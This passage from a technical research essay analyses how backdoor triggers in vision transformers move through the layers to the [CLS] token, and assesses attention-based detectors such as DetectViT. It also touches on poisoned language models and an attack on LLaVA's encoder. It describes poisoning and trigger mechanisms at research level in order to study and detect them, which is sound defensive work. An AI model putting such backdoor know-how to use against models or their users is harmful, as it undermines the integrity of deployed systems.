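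$$g_{P,t}-g_{C,c} = \underbrace{(g_{C,t}-g_{C,c})}_{\text{trigger alone}} + \underbrace{(g_{P,c}-g_{C,c})}_{\text{weights alone}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{interaction}} .$$

For a backdoor triggered by a phrase, the total change was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone contributed 0.0, and their interaction contributed the remaining 18.2.

The paired images of Karayalçin and colleagues correspond to $g_{P,t}-g_{P,c}$, which is the effect of the trigger alone plus the interaction. Their direction therefore includes the change in activations that the trigger would cause even in a network without a backdoor. That part is tiny in these language models, but it could be larger for a visible trigger like Hello Kitty. Running the same pairs through a clean network would measure it.

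Zeng and colleagues also sorted the 60 dictionary features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the trigger was a rare word and the attacker had relabelled the poisoned examples, 35 of the 60 were active mainly when a poisoned model received a triggered input, and the trigger suppressed another 14. One of those 14 had an average activity of 13.0 on clean inputs to the poisoned model and 0.0 on triggered ones, which resembles the lost class feature $c_y$ in the simplified model above. In clean-label attacks, where the attacker adds triggers only to examples that already belong to the target class, only 10 of the 60 features depended on the combination of trigger and poisoned model. Most of the others also had normal functions or had changed even for clean inputs. All the image attacks that Karayalçin and colleagues tested change labels, so the single direction they found may not carry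 over to clean-label attacks.

Tools exist for a similar analysis of images. Kim and colleagues' dictionaries cover the residual stream, where the backdoor direction lies. Karayalçin and colleagues also cite work by Gorton, who used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Gorton later used them with Lewis to study adversarial examples. Neither project concerned backdoors. Karayalçin and colleagues leave the search for backdoor circuits to future work and suggest using automated tools with a known trigger. With a dictionary trained on a backdoored vision transformer, an experimenter could write $r$ as a sum of a few features and remove them one at a time. If removing a feature stopped the attack but left the recall of the target class intact, that feature would be a good candidate for one that represents the trigger itself.

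## How the trigger signal moves through the layers of a vision transformer

The steering results so far came from a single layer in each model. Karayalçin and colleagues also repeated the intervention at every layer, and the resulting curves show how far the trigger's signal has travelled at each depth. These curves are their main evidence that models process fixed patches differently internally from faint distributed triggers.

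The [CLS] version of the backdoor direction adds the real trigger's average shift at the [CLS] token to that token and leaves the other 196 tokens unchanged. If this makes the model classify clean images as the target class, then [CLS] normally holds enough of the signal at that layer to decide the outcome. If it has no effect, the signal is still in the patch tokens. The all-token version adds to every token its own average shift, so it works when the trigger changes the tokens in roughly the same way in every image.

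### The steering curves

With BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended, all-token steering works best in the earliest layers, where adding the direction gives a high attack success rate (ASR). With WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the same intervention in the early layers gives a lower ASR than the real trigger.

For most attacks, steering [CLS] in the early layers barely changes the ASR or the recovered accuracy (RA). The ASR then climbs steeply over two or three layers. This climb begins earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the fixed triggers.

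Karayalçin and colleagues give exact layers only for SSBA. Its ASR starts to rise at layer 5 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and at layer 6 on CIFAR-10, though the RA on CIFAR-10 starts to rise at layer 5. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the curves look slightly different, but the rise still begins at layer 5 or 6. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker backdoors in those models, whose ASR is below 95%. They report that each of the other attacks also has a characteristic curve that persists across datasets.

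The RA often keeps rising after the ASR jumps. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that some of the trigger's signal may remain in the patch tokens at that point, which would mean that the [CLS] token does not receive it all at once.

To see whether the pattern depends on the ViT-B/16 design, they fine-tuned two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet and backdoored both with BadNets and WaNet at a poisoning rate of 10%. DeiT-S is a smaller model with the same general layout. Swin-S restricts attention to windows of neighbouring tokens and has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over all tokens instead. With BadNets, all-token steering worked from the earliest layers, while [CLS] steering worked only in the last few. With WaNet, all-token steering worked only from a few layers in, and [CLS] steering began to work around the middle of the network.

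This replication is useful but narrow. It compares one patch with one warp, and the two differ in area, repetition and visibility. Training also differed, because WaNet needed 20 epochs of fine-tuning to reach a high ASR and BadNets only 5. On Swin-S, the averaged vector also understates the effect of a patch trigger. If the trigger shifts only 2% of the tokens, the average moves by 2% of that shift, whereas a trigger that shifts every token in the same way moves the average by the full amount. BadNets would therefore look "late" on Swin-S until the later layers had spread its signal, even if some tokens carried it early.

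### The order of arrival in numbers

Another experiment by Karayalçin and colleagues gives a rough numerical check on the order in which the attacks reach [CLS]. They altered triggered images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches step by step for small pixel changes that make a model change its answer. Some of the images returned to their true class. At each layer, they used cosine similarity to compare the change PGD caused in [CLS] with the backdoor direction. A value of −1 means that PGD moved [CLS] exactly opposite to the trigger's average shift, and 0 means that the two were at right angles. If [CLS] does not yet carry the trigger's signal at a layer, PGD has nothing to reverse there.

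The table gives the average values for the images that returned to their true class, in the CIFAR-10 models with 10% poisoning.

| Layer | BadNets | TrojanNN | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.57 | −0.25 |
| 6 | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.73 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| 7 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.81 | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| 8 | −0.16 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.87 |
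| 9 | −0.40 | −0.77 | −0.94 | −0.82 | −0.91 | −0.90 |
| 10 | −0.85 | −0.81 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.95 | −0.90 |

The faint triggers (WaNet, SSBA and BPP) are all beyond −0.5 by layer 6. The fixed triggers pass that value later and at different layers, with TrojanNN and Blended at layer 8 and BadNets at layer 10. The steering curves show the same order.

Input-Aware, the attack whose trigger varies most from image to image, is included only in the CIFAR-100 models. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its similarity is −0.01 at layer 9 and −0.08 at layer 10, then falls to −0.78 at layer 11. The other six attacks already range from −0.42 (TrojanNN) to −0.92 (SSBA) at layer 9, so Input-Aware is the last to show a strongly negative similarity.

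The measure has weaknesses. SSBA's −0.57 at layer 4 mostly reflects something other than the reversal of a trigger, because PGD gives −0.48 at the same layer when it starts from clean images, which have no trigger to reverse. The measure is also biased in favour of the early-late contrast, because Karayalçin and colleagues let PGD change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. That is enough to undo much of a faint trigger in the pixels themselves but not to erase a bright patch, so PGD may be able to counteract a visible trigger only after the network has detected it. The steering curves don't share this bias because they don't involve PGD, so their agreement with the PGD results gives the contrast some support.

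The gaps between attacks also vary. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, WaNet passes −0.5 at layer 5, SSBA at layer 6 and TrojanNN at layer 7, so only one layer separates TrojanNN's patch from SSBA's faint image-wide trigger. The layer for a single attack can also change between datasets. At 1% poisoning, BadNets reaches −0.5 at layer 8 on CIFAR-100 and at layer 10 on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-100 model is weak evidence because its ASR is only 39.5%.

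### The proposed explanation

Karayalçin and colleagues explain the difference by how the network can detect each trigger. They argue that it can detect the small, image-wide changes made by WaNet, SSBA and BPP in each token separately, but that fixed patterns need detectors that depend on position. With Blended, these detectors respond to the separate parts of Hello Kitty, and only later can the network combine their outputs into a single "trigger present" signal. The researchers apply the same reasoning to BadNets and TrojanNN, whose patterns always occupy the same place.

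They also conclude from the all-token curves that the earliest layers have not yet moved information about a fixed trigger between patches, and that the trigger's parts do not yet share one representation. Their evidence is that a separate shift for each position works very well in these layers.

The explanation therefore rests on early all-token steering and on when the trigger signal reaches [CLS]. These observations need separate treatment because much of the all-token contrast would appear regardless of what the network did.

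### What averaging alone predicts

The patch embedding, the step that turns pixels into tokens, is linear, so adding the all-token direction there amounts to adding the average pixel change to the image. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Karayalçin and colleagues, shows how close the resulting image is to a properly triggered one.

Let $E$ be the learned matrix of the embedding, $\delta_j(x)$ the change that the trigger makes to the pixels of patch $j$ in image $x$, and $\bar\delta_j$ the average of that change over many images. The steered token differs from the properly triggered one by

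$$E\left(\bar\delta_j - \delta_j(x)\right),$$

so everything depends on how much the pixel change varies between images. With $\bar x$ for the average image, $q$ for the pattern in a pasted patch, $k$ for the blended picture, $\alpha$ for the blend ratio, $m$ for the displacement at a pixel and $\nabla x$ for the local slope in brightness, the three main cases are as follows.

| Trigger | Pixel change in one image | Average change | Steered image minus triggered image |
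|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch (inside its square) | $q - x$ | $q - \bar x$ | $x - \bar x$ |
| Blended | $\alpha(k - x)$ | $\alpha(k - \bar x)$ | $\alpha(x - \bar x)$ |
| Warp | about $m\cdot\nabla x$ | about $m\cdot\nabla\bar x$, close to 0 | about $-m\cdot\nabla x$ |

For Blended, the average change contains the whole pattern $k$ at full strength, and the error is only a faint copy of the image's own content. The average change for a warp is close to zero, so almost all of the trigger is in the error.

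A row of four pixels is enough to show this. Image A has a dark-to-bright edge and image B a bright-to-dark one. The Blended pattern has stripes with values 250, 0, 250, 0, mixed in at $\alpha = 0.2$. The warp samples each pixel half a pixel further to the right, so each new value is the average of the old one and its right-hand neighbour. The brightness just beyond the row equals that of the last pixel. Half a pixel is realistic because, at the strength of 0.5 that Nguyen and Tran chose for WaNet, the control points move by half a pixel on average along each axis.

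| | Image A | Image B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pixels | 40, 40, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 40, 40 | 120, 120, 120, 120 |
| Change from blending | 42, −8, 10, −40 | 10, −40, 42, −8 | 26, −24, 26, −24 |
| Change from warping | 0, 80, 0, 0 | 0, −80, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the average blending change to image A gives pixel values of 66, 16, 226 and 176, while the real trigger gives 82, 32, 210 and 160. Each value is off by 16, but the drop from the bright stripe to the dark one in each pair is 50 in both versions, so the average change reproduces the stripes at full strength. Adding the average warping change leaves image A as it was, although the real warp changes one of its pixels by 80. Warping changes don't cancel this exactly in real photographs, but they roughly cancel over thousands of them because a given spot has dark-to-bright edges about as often as bright-to-dark ones.

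A pasted patch lies between the two. Pasting the stripes over image A would give 250, 0, 250, 0, while steering gives 170, −80, 330, 80. Steering keeps the stripes' full contrast of 250, but the image's own edge remains visible and some values fall outside the valid pixel range. Steering still works for BadNets and TrojanNN in the early layers, so these differences evidently don't prevent it from working in their networks.

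BPP behaves like the warp. Rounding to 32 levels moves values up about as often as down, so the average change is close to zero.

The arithmetic does not force the average of Input-Aware's generated patterns to vanish, so the training matters more here. Nguyen and Tran trained the classifier to ignore patterns made for other images, and an average over many patterns is mismatched in the same way. When they left out only this step, the classifier gave the correct label for just 10% or so of images that carried another image's pattern, so a pattern made for one image worked on other images too. The steering result for Input-Aware may therefore reflect this training step more than a general property of input-dependent triggers.

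The calculation removes most of the early all-token contrast's value as evidence. Steering a BadNets or Blended model at the embedding amounts to putting the trigger back into the image, which would work however the later layers processed it. Its success is therefore not evidence that the layers have kept information about the trigger in separate patches, or that the trigger's parts lack a shared representation. The failure with WaNet is equally uninformative, because the average contains almost no trigger.

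The calculation no longer holds in later layers, because they are not linear. Suppose a unit measures the smaller of the two brightness jumps on either side of the second pixel. In clean image A the jumps are 0 and 160, so the unit gives 0. After the warp the pixels are 40, 120, 200, 200, so both jumps are 80 and the unit gives 80. In image B it also goes from 0 to 80. The pixel changes had opposite signs in the two images and cancelled when averaged, but this feature rises by 80 in both, so its average change is also 80. Once a network computes features like this, all-token steering can work for a warp.

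The depth at which all-token steering starts to work for WaNet therefore marks where the network has converted changes that differ between images into a common signal. In DeiT-S and Swin-S, this takes a few layers. The failure of all-token steering before that depth isn't informative.

### Can single tokens detect a faint trigger?

The unit in the example detects softened edges, which a token could do without information from its neighbours. But softened edges are not enough to identify a WaNet trigger. In Nguyen and Tran's noise mode, images keep their correct labels but carry the trigger's warp plus a random offset of up to one pixel at every point, so their edges are soft too. To tell them from triggered images, the network has to detect whether neighbouring pixels have moved together in the way the trigger moves them.

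After CIFAR images are enlarged sevenfold, a token 16 pixels wide covers only 2.3 original pixels across. If the attacker warps the image before the enlargement, a token contains little more than a 2 × 2 block of original pixels, which is hardly enough to compare displacements. The network may need attention to combine information from several neighbouring tokens and recognize the warp.

The steering curves for SSBA rise at layer 5 or 6, which is also later than expected if each token could detect the faint trigger on its own. In that case, tokens could recognize the trigger in the first block, and attention could pass the result to [CLS] in the second. If the network instead detects the trigger in small neighbourhoods and then pools the results over the image, that would explain both the delay and why these triggers still arrive before the others.

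The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the network can find an image-wide trigger in many places at once. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) deleted randomly chosen patches from triggered images. With BadNets, the ASR on vision transformers fell sharply even when they removed little of the image. Accuracy on clean images from CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset fell only slightly when they removed almost half. The deletions had less effect on image-wide triggers, including WaNet. We would expect this if the evidence for BadNets is in a few tokens and the evidence for WaNet is spread across many.

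### Do fixed triggers need detectors tied to a position?

In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a patch trigger still works when it is moved after training. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with a trigger that exactly filled the central patch, then placed the trigger in each of the 196 patches in turn. When the trigger replaced the pixels, its success rate averaged 99.3% across all positions. When they added a much fainter pattern to the existing pixels, the average was 79.8%. Both versions were weaker in the four corner patches. In a small convolutional network, by contrast, a 3 × 3 trigger worked only in its exact training position. A shift of a few pixels disabled it, and its average success rate over 900 positions was around 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

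A vision transformer can learn to recognize a patch trigger almost anywhere, even if it has only seen it in one place, so a fixed patch need not have a detector tied to its position. But Liu and colleagues also found triggers that depended heavily on position. When trained in the top left corner instead of the centre, their faint pattern worked well only in its own row and column of patches. In their comparison of complete attacks, a one-patch BadNets trigger succeeded 97.8 to 99.9% of the time in its training position, but its average over all positions was 14.5% on CIFAR-10, 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.2% on ImageNet. BadViT, an attack that optimizes its patch to attract the model's attention, succeeded at least 99.8% of the time everywhere.

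The difference between their two results for visible patches is large, and they don't explain it. The trigger's position during training may be part of the reason, given how badly the corner position did. Whatever the cause, some patch attacks produce detectors tied to a position and others don't. Karayalçin and colleagues did not test their models with the triggers moved. Doing so would take minutes with their existing networks and would show whether the attacks that reach [CLS] late are also the ones that depend on position.

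When a trigger covers the whole image, as a blended Hello Kitty picture does, a network may need different features for different parts of the trigger without depending on where those parts are. Doan and colleagues cut triggered images into patches and shuffled them. For ReFool, an attack that blends a reflection into the image, the shuffling kept every piece of the reflection but moved nearly all of them, and the attack success rate on vision transformers fell only slightly. Clean accuracy dropped steeply because the shuffling also scrambled the objects.

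If Blended resembles ReFool in this respect, then Karayalçin and colleagues are right that its parts need different features but wrong that detection depends on position. Either way, the network would need extra processing before it could send one common signal to [CLS], so Blended's later arrival is consistent with both explanations. Shuffling the patches of a Blended image would show whether detection depends on position.

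### Area, repetition and faintness

It is still unclear which property of a trigger determines when its signal arrives. Comparing BadNets with WaNet doesn't answer this, because they differ in every respect. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that supplied the models, sorts 20 attacks by properties of their triggers, and two of them break the usual pairing between how much of the image a trigger covers and whether it varies from image to image. It lists Blended as covering the whole image and the same for every image, and Input-Aware as local and specific to each image.

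| Attacks | Area | Pattern | To the eye | All-token steering in early layers | Signal in [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, TrojanNN | Local | Fixed | Visible | Works | Late |
| Blended | Image-wide | Fixed | Visible | Works | Late, but before BadNets |
| Input-Aware | Set by a mask | Input-dependent | Visible | Falls short | Last layer (PGD measure) |
| WaNet, BPP, SSBA | Image-wide | Input-dependent | Faint | Falls short for WaNet and BPP | Early |

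In these results, early all-token steering works when the trigger repeats across images and fails when it varies. It works for Blended even though that trigger covers the whole image, and it fails for Input-Aware even though that trigger is not faint. Averaging would be expected to produce this pattern, and Input-Aware's training also contributes to it.

Neither the area a trigger covers nor its variation between images explains on its own how early the signal reaches [CLS]. Blended covers the whole image, as WaNet does, but its signal arrives later. Input-Aware's trigger varies between images, yet its signal seems to arrive last. Control over the training doesn't explain the order either. The attacker has that control in both WaNet, which is early, and Input-Aware, while SSBA only adds poisoned images and is still early.

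In this table, the early attacks are exactly the faint ones. This may be because WaNet, BPP and SSBA each leave the same kind of local trace across the whole image, such as softened edges, rounded colours or fine noise. One type of detector, applied to every token, can then find the trigger all over the image. Faintness itself is a less plausible explanation, since a weaker signal should, if anything, be harder to find.

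The number of tokens that carry a feature affects how strongly it reaches [CLS]. Suppose an attention head averages uniformly over all 197 tokens. If 196 of them carry the same feature, [CLS] receives it at 99.5% of its strength. If only 4 carry it, as with a small square in the corner, [CLS] receives 2%. A patch trigger therefore needs a head that attends mainly to its tokens, and an earlier layer must have made those tokens distinguishable. With Blended, nearly every token carries evidence, but the features differ, so averaging leaves only a weak trace of each. The network would first have to convert them into a common signal. This predicts that the signal from Blended arrives after WaNet's and before BadNets', which is the order on CIFAR-10. Real heads do not average uniformly, so the argument gives a reason for a delay but does not predict its length.

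Input-Aware needs a further step. Nguyen and Tran note that its classifier must match the trigger to the image's content, since the same pattern on another image should have no effect. The network can do this only after processing some of that content, so it would detect the trigger closer to the last layers. Alternatively, the trigger may shift [CLS] earlier but in a different direction for each image, so that the shifts largely cancel in the average until the network settles on the target class. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by checking at each layer whether the individual shifts in [CLS] are small, or large but in different directions.

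On this account, the networks do process BadNets and WaNet triggers differently on the way to [CLS]. The attacks should be distinguished by how much processing the network needs to represent all the evidence for a trigger as one shared feature, rather than by whether the trigger is "static" or "distributed". This is a difference of degree, as the intermediate position of Blended and TrojanNN on CIFAR-10 also suggests.

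The evidence for this is thin. Blended and Input-Aware are each the only attack in their row of the table, Input-Aware exists only for CIFAR-100, and each combination of attack, dataset and poisoning rate has only one trained network. It is unknown how much the layers would shift if the same backdoor were trained again with a different random seed, and a shift of one or two layers would be enough to reorder several attacks. It is also debatable whether Blended counts as visible. Wu and colleagues list it as invisible, although people in two separate tests spotted it almost every time. Under their classification, Blended would be a faint trigger that arrives late, and faintness could no longer explain when triggers arrive.

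The study also includes no attack that is faint, image-wide and fixed. According to Wu and colleagues, the low-frequency attack that Karayalçin and colleagues dropped for its low ASR belongs in that group, and so does FTrojan. A faint fixed patch, like the one Liu and colleagues added to a single token, is missing too.

Two simple triggers would show whether a trigger reaches [CLS] early because it is faint or because it leaves the same local trace in every token. The first is a set of bold stripes across the whole image, spaced so that every token receives the same piece of the pattern. It is visible and fixed, but a single type of detector can find it everywhere. The second is a fixed field of random noise blended in very weakly, which is hard to see and different in every token. If the shared local trace matters, the stripes should reach [CLS] as early as the WaNet trigger, and the noise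 as late as the Hello Kitty trigger. If faintness matters, the noise should match WaNet and the stripes should match Hello Kitty.

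## What patch and image-wide triggers do to attention heads

The steering curves show at what depth a trigger's signal reaches [CLS], but not which attention heads carry it there. The averaging argument suggests that a small patch depends on heads that concentrate on its tokens. If so, those heads' attention weights should reveal the patch. Attention weights are easy to record while a model runs, and several teams have used them to look for triggers.

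### Reading a head's attention

In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) record each head's attention weights for [CLS], leave out the weight that [CLS] gives to itself, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. With 196 patches, a head that attends evenly gives each patch about 0.5%. A 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer produces 144 sets of weights per image, and each set can be drawn as a heat map over the image.

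The map shows where a head reads but not what it finds there. Let $a_j$ be the share of patch $j$ and $v_j$ the content that the head takes from it, so that the head adds $\sum_j a_j v_j$ to [CLS]. If a trigger changes these to $a'_j$ and $v'_j$, the head's output changes by

$$\sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v'_j \;+\; \sum_j a_j\,(v'_j - v_j).$$

The first sum is the effect of redirecting attention, and the second is the effect of changing the tokens' content while attention stays as it was. If a head goes from attending evenly to 196 patches to giving 90% of its attention to a single triggered one, it picks up about 176 times as much of that patch's feature. If an image-wide trigger puts the same feature into every token, redirecting attention doesn't change how much of the feature the head picks up, because its attention shares always add up to 1.

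Redirected attention could still help an image-wide trigger whose evidence differs from patch to patch, like the blended Hello Kitty.

### Earlier evidence from attention maps

In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues compared patch and blended triggers in two DeiT transformers and two ResNets. They fine-tuned each model on ImageNet for one epoch with 10% of the images poisoned. In DeiT-T, the smaller transformer, a white 16-pixel square that exactly filled one patch succeeded on 96.3% of images, and the attention map averaged over all layers brightened at the square. When they shifted the square to straddle four patches, it still succeeded 91.1% of the time but hardly changed the map. The same shift hardly affected the success rate in the ResNets.

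The Hello Kitty trigger hardly changed the attention map either. When Yuan and colleagues blended it into the training images at 2% and tested it at 20%, it succeeded on about 21% of images in both transformers and almost 95% in both ResNets. They concluded that transformers are more sensitive to patch-sized triggers than to blended ones.

That conclusion depends heavily on the 2% setting. At 4%, success rates in the transformers rose to 91.5% and 94.8%, compared with more than 99% in the ResNets. Doan and colleagues also trained standard vision transformers on three datasets, where WaNet's success rates were at least 99.7%, slightly higher than those of BadNets. Transformers can evidently learn image-wide triggers very well, and a single epoch with an extremely faint pattern may be too little training.

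In *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, Subramanya, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues used attention to locate triggers. They combined the attention of all layers with gradients to map the regions that mattered most for a prediction, covered the top region and classified the image again. In the main attack, the trigger was a 30-pixel square that was never visible in the training images. For the standard ViT-Base model, covering the region cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The same defence did not help ResNet-50, where the rate rose from 34.8% to 37.2%. However, the two kinds of network needed different mapping methods, which may explain some of the difference.

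With WaNet, covering the top region lowered the attack success rate on ViT-Base only from 41.8% to 36.0%, and covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%. WaNet warps the whole image, so covering one region leaves most of the trigger in place.

Doan and colleagues built a detector based on their experiments with deleted and shuffled patches. It needs no attention maps. The detector repeats each operation many times and flags an image if its predicted class changes unusually often under deletion, as with BadNets, or unusually rarely under shuffling, as with blended reflections. On a standard vision transformer, it caught 90 to 96% of BadNets images and 84 to 91% of images with blended reflections. False alarms were rare for BadNets on two datasets but reached 35% on Tiny ImageNet.

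### Two patterns across heads

Huang and colleagues studied how attention heads within a layer differ. They argue that on clean images, heads attend to different places but concentrate their attention to a similar degree. A prominent patch draws nearly all heads to one spot, which the researchers call complete attention hijacking. A faint blended pattern makes the heads differ in how concentrated their attention is, with some spreading it across nearly the whole image and others fixing on a few image patches. The researchers call this partial attention hijacking.

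They measure each pattern with a score. For a layer with $H$ heads, let $\tilde a^{(h)}$ be the list of patch shares for head $h$. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of heads:

$$c = \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}}\sum_{h<h'}\frac{\tilde a^{(h)}\cdot\tilde a^{(h')}}{\lVert\tilde a^{(h)}\rVert\,\lVert\tilde a^{(h')}\rVert}.$$

The other score starts from the entropy of each head's attention, which is 0 when the head attends to a single patch and highest when it attends to all patches evenly. It is the variance of these entropies across the heads:

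$$E_h = -\sum_j \tilde a^{(h)}_j \ln \tilde a^{(h)}_j, \qquad v = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h\left(E_h-\bar E\right)^2 .$$

A toy layer with three heads and four patches shows how the scores behave.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Consistency | Entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Trigger in patch 4 | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |
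| Faint image-wide trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

In the clean row, any two heads have a dot product of 0.16 and each head has a squared length of 0.52, so the cosine between any two heads is 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. In the second row, every cosine is 0.81/0.82 = 0.99. In the third row, the three cosines are 0.69, 0.50 and 0.14, which average 0.44. The entropies in the third row are 1.39, 0.94 and 0, with a mean of 0.78. Their squared distances from the mean are 0.37, 0.03 and 0.60, which gives a variance of 0.33.

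A high consistency score doesn't prove that the heads have converged on a trigger, because three heads that all spread their attention evenly would also score a perfect 1. Huang and colleagues rely on heat maps to show convergence, and in these the heads do concentrate their attention on the patch.

### How well the scores detect triggered images

For each image, the detector takes the highest value of each score across all layers. It flags the image if either value is more than three standard deviations above the average for 128 clean calibration photographs. These photographs can come from any source, and by default Huang and colleagues used iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures.

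They tested the detector on four attacks:

- BadViT puts one optimized patch in the top left corner, on a DeiT-T that classifies the objects in Caltech-101.
- TrojViT uses several optimized patches, whose positions depend on the image, on a DeiT-S that classifies Tiny ImageNet.
- BadCLIP puts one optimized patch in the centre. Its model is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and the test images come from ImageNet.
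- BadVision blends an optimized pattern into the whole image. It targets the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a system that joins a vision transformer to a language model, and the task is to write captions.

Five other detectors served as comparisons. TeCo, Scale-Up and Doan and colleagues' patch processing measure how the predicted class changes when the image is altered, so they cannot handle captions. DeDe and BackdoorIDS use the encoder's output. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of triggered images flagged, the percentage of clean images flagged and the AUC, which is the chance that a random triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one.

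| Detector | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0 / 61.9 / 0.63 | 55.0 / 51.8 / 0.51 | 99.2 / 39.5 / 0.89 | – |
| Scale-Up | 88.7 / 30.7 / 0.81 | 85.0 / 42.0 / 0.74 | 91.8 / 65.0 / 0.66 | – |
| Patch processing | 90.6 / 18.4 / 0.89 | 87.6 / 21.4 / 0.85 | 87.0 / 26.8 / 0.82 | – |
| DeDe | 64.0 / 23.3 / 0.78 | 50.2 / 25.8 / 0.72 | 55.1 / 28.0 / 0.69 | 7.0 / 29.7 / 0.50 |
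| BackdoorIDS | 80.8 / 9.7 / – | 5.0 / 10.8 / – | 93.2 / 16.9 / – | 96.0 / 16.0 / – |
| DetectViT | 100 / 1.6 / 1.00 | 90.8 / 5.9 / 0.95 | 100 / 0.2 / 1.00 | 96.0 / 3.0 / 0.99 |

DetectViT is clearly the best of the six, but only 5% of the test images carried a trigger, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to the number of triggered images. For TrojViT, it caught 454 of 500 triggered images but also flagged about 564 of 9,500 clean ones. The false-alarm rate also depends on the source of the calibration photographs. For BadCLIP, it is 0.2% with the best of seven sources and 8.5% with pictures of food.

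### Does each kind of trigger have its own pattern?

Huang and colleagues ran the detector with each score alone. The first three numeric columns show the percentages of triggered and clean images flagged. The last column shows the highest layer average of the relevant score, which is consistency for the first three attacks and entropy variance for BadVision.

| Attack | Consistency alone | Entropy variance alone | Both | Peak, clean → triggered |
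|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100 / 0.54 | 80.4 / 1.06 | 100 / 1.58 | 0.840 → 1.000 |
| TrojViT | 90.4 / 4.22 | 44.2 / 1.76 | 90.8 / 5.94 | 0.932 → 0.982 |
| BadCLIP | 100 / 0.02 | 89.5 / 0.16 | 100 / 0.17 | 0.878 → 0.998 |
| BadVision | 0 / 0 | 96.0 / 3.00 | 96.0 / 3.00 | 1.037 → 2.259 |

The consistency score flags none of the BadVision images, which supports the idea that a faint image-wide trigger doesn't make the heads' attention more alike. But the entropy variance flags most of the BadViT and BadCLIP images too, so uneven concentration isn't unique to image-wide triggers.

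A patch can produce both patterns. Suppose one head gives a trigger patch 99% of its attention, another gives it 60%, and each spreads the remainder evenly over the other 195 patches. The cosine similarity between their attention patterns is 0.999, but their entropies are 0.11 and 2.78 because the second head still gives 40% of its attention to the rest of the image.

Clean and triggered heads differ less than the toy case suggests. In the layer where overlap is greatest, heads on clean images already have an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.93. Clean heads in the BadVision model also vary in how many patches they cover. An entropy of $E$ corresponds to even attention over $e^E$ patches, so a variance of 1.04 means that the number of patches a typical head covers differs from the average by a factor of roughly 2.8. With the trigger, the factor is about 4.5. For all four attacks, the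 scores tend to peak in the deeper layers.

The main difficulty is that almost everything else changes along with the type of trigger. BadVision is the only image-wide attack in the main comparison, and it uses a larger encoder (576 patches per image instead of 49 or 196) and a different task. All three patch attacks use optimized patches, and BadViT's was designed to attract attention. BadViT and BadCLIP also fill exactly one token each, the case in which Yuan and colleagues saw attention shift. A plain white square that straddles several patches might not hijack attention completely. The comparison doesn't include WaNet, BPP or SSBA, so it provides little evidence about the faint, input-dependent triggers for which Karayalçin and colleagues found early signals in [CLS].

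Huang and colleagues come close to a fair comparison in an appendix, where they replaced BadCLIP's patch with an optimized image-wide trigger and kept the same CLIP encoder, training framework and test set. DetectViT flagged 99.1% of the triggered images and 0.6% of the clean ones, but they don't report which score was responsible for the detections. If it was the entropy variance, the case for two patterns would be much stronger.

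DRUPE, another attack in the appendix, is evidence against a simple division between patch and image-wide triggers. It uses a patch trigger, but its training aims to keep triggered images statistically close to clean ones inside the network. Entropy variance accounts for nearly all detections of DRUPE. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trigger's visual form doesn't reliably determine which score detects it.

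### Do the patterns come from the trigger or the backdoor?

DetectViT's scores, like the backdoor direction, come only from the backdoored network, so the abnormal attention could be how any network responds to an odd-looking patch.

TrojViT puts its backdoor in the final classification layer and leaves the encoder, including all its attention heads, unmodified, but the heads still converge on the patches. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that their scores respond to anything that influences attention, including adversarial examples. The maps by Subramanya and colleagues are open to the same interpretation, because they trained only the last linear layer and froze the rest of the network. The maps depended partly on that layer through the gradients, but the attention was that of a clean model.

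Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *C² ATTACK*, ran the missing control for BadNets by fine-tuning one CLIP model on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on poisoned ones. They then described individual heads' outputs with TextSpan, which finds the words that best match each output, chosen here from a list of labels for objects and textures. The table shows how many of a head's top five concepts stayed the same when the trigger was present.

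| Head | After clean training | After backdoor training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

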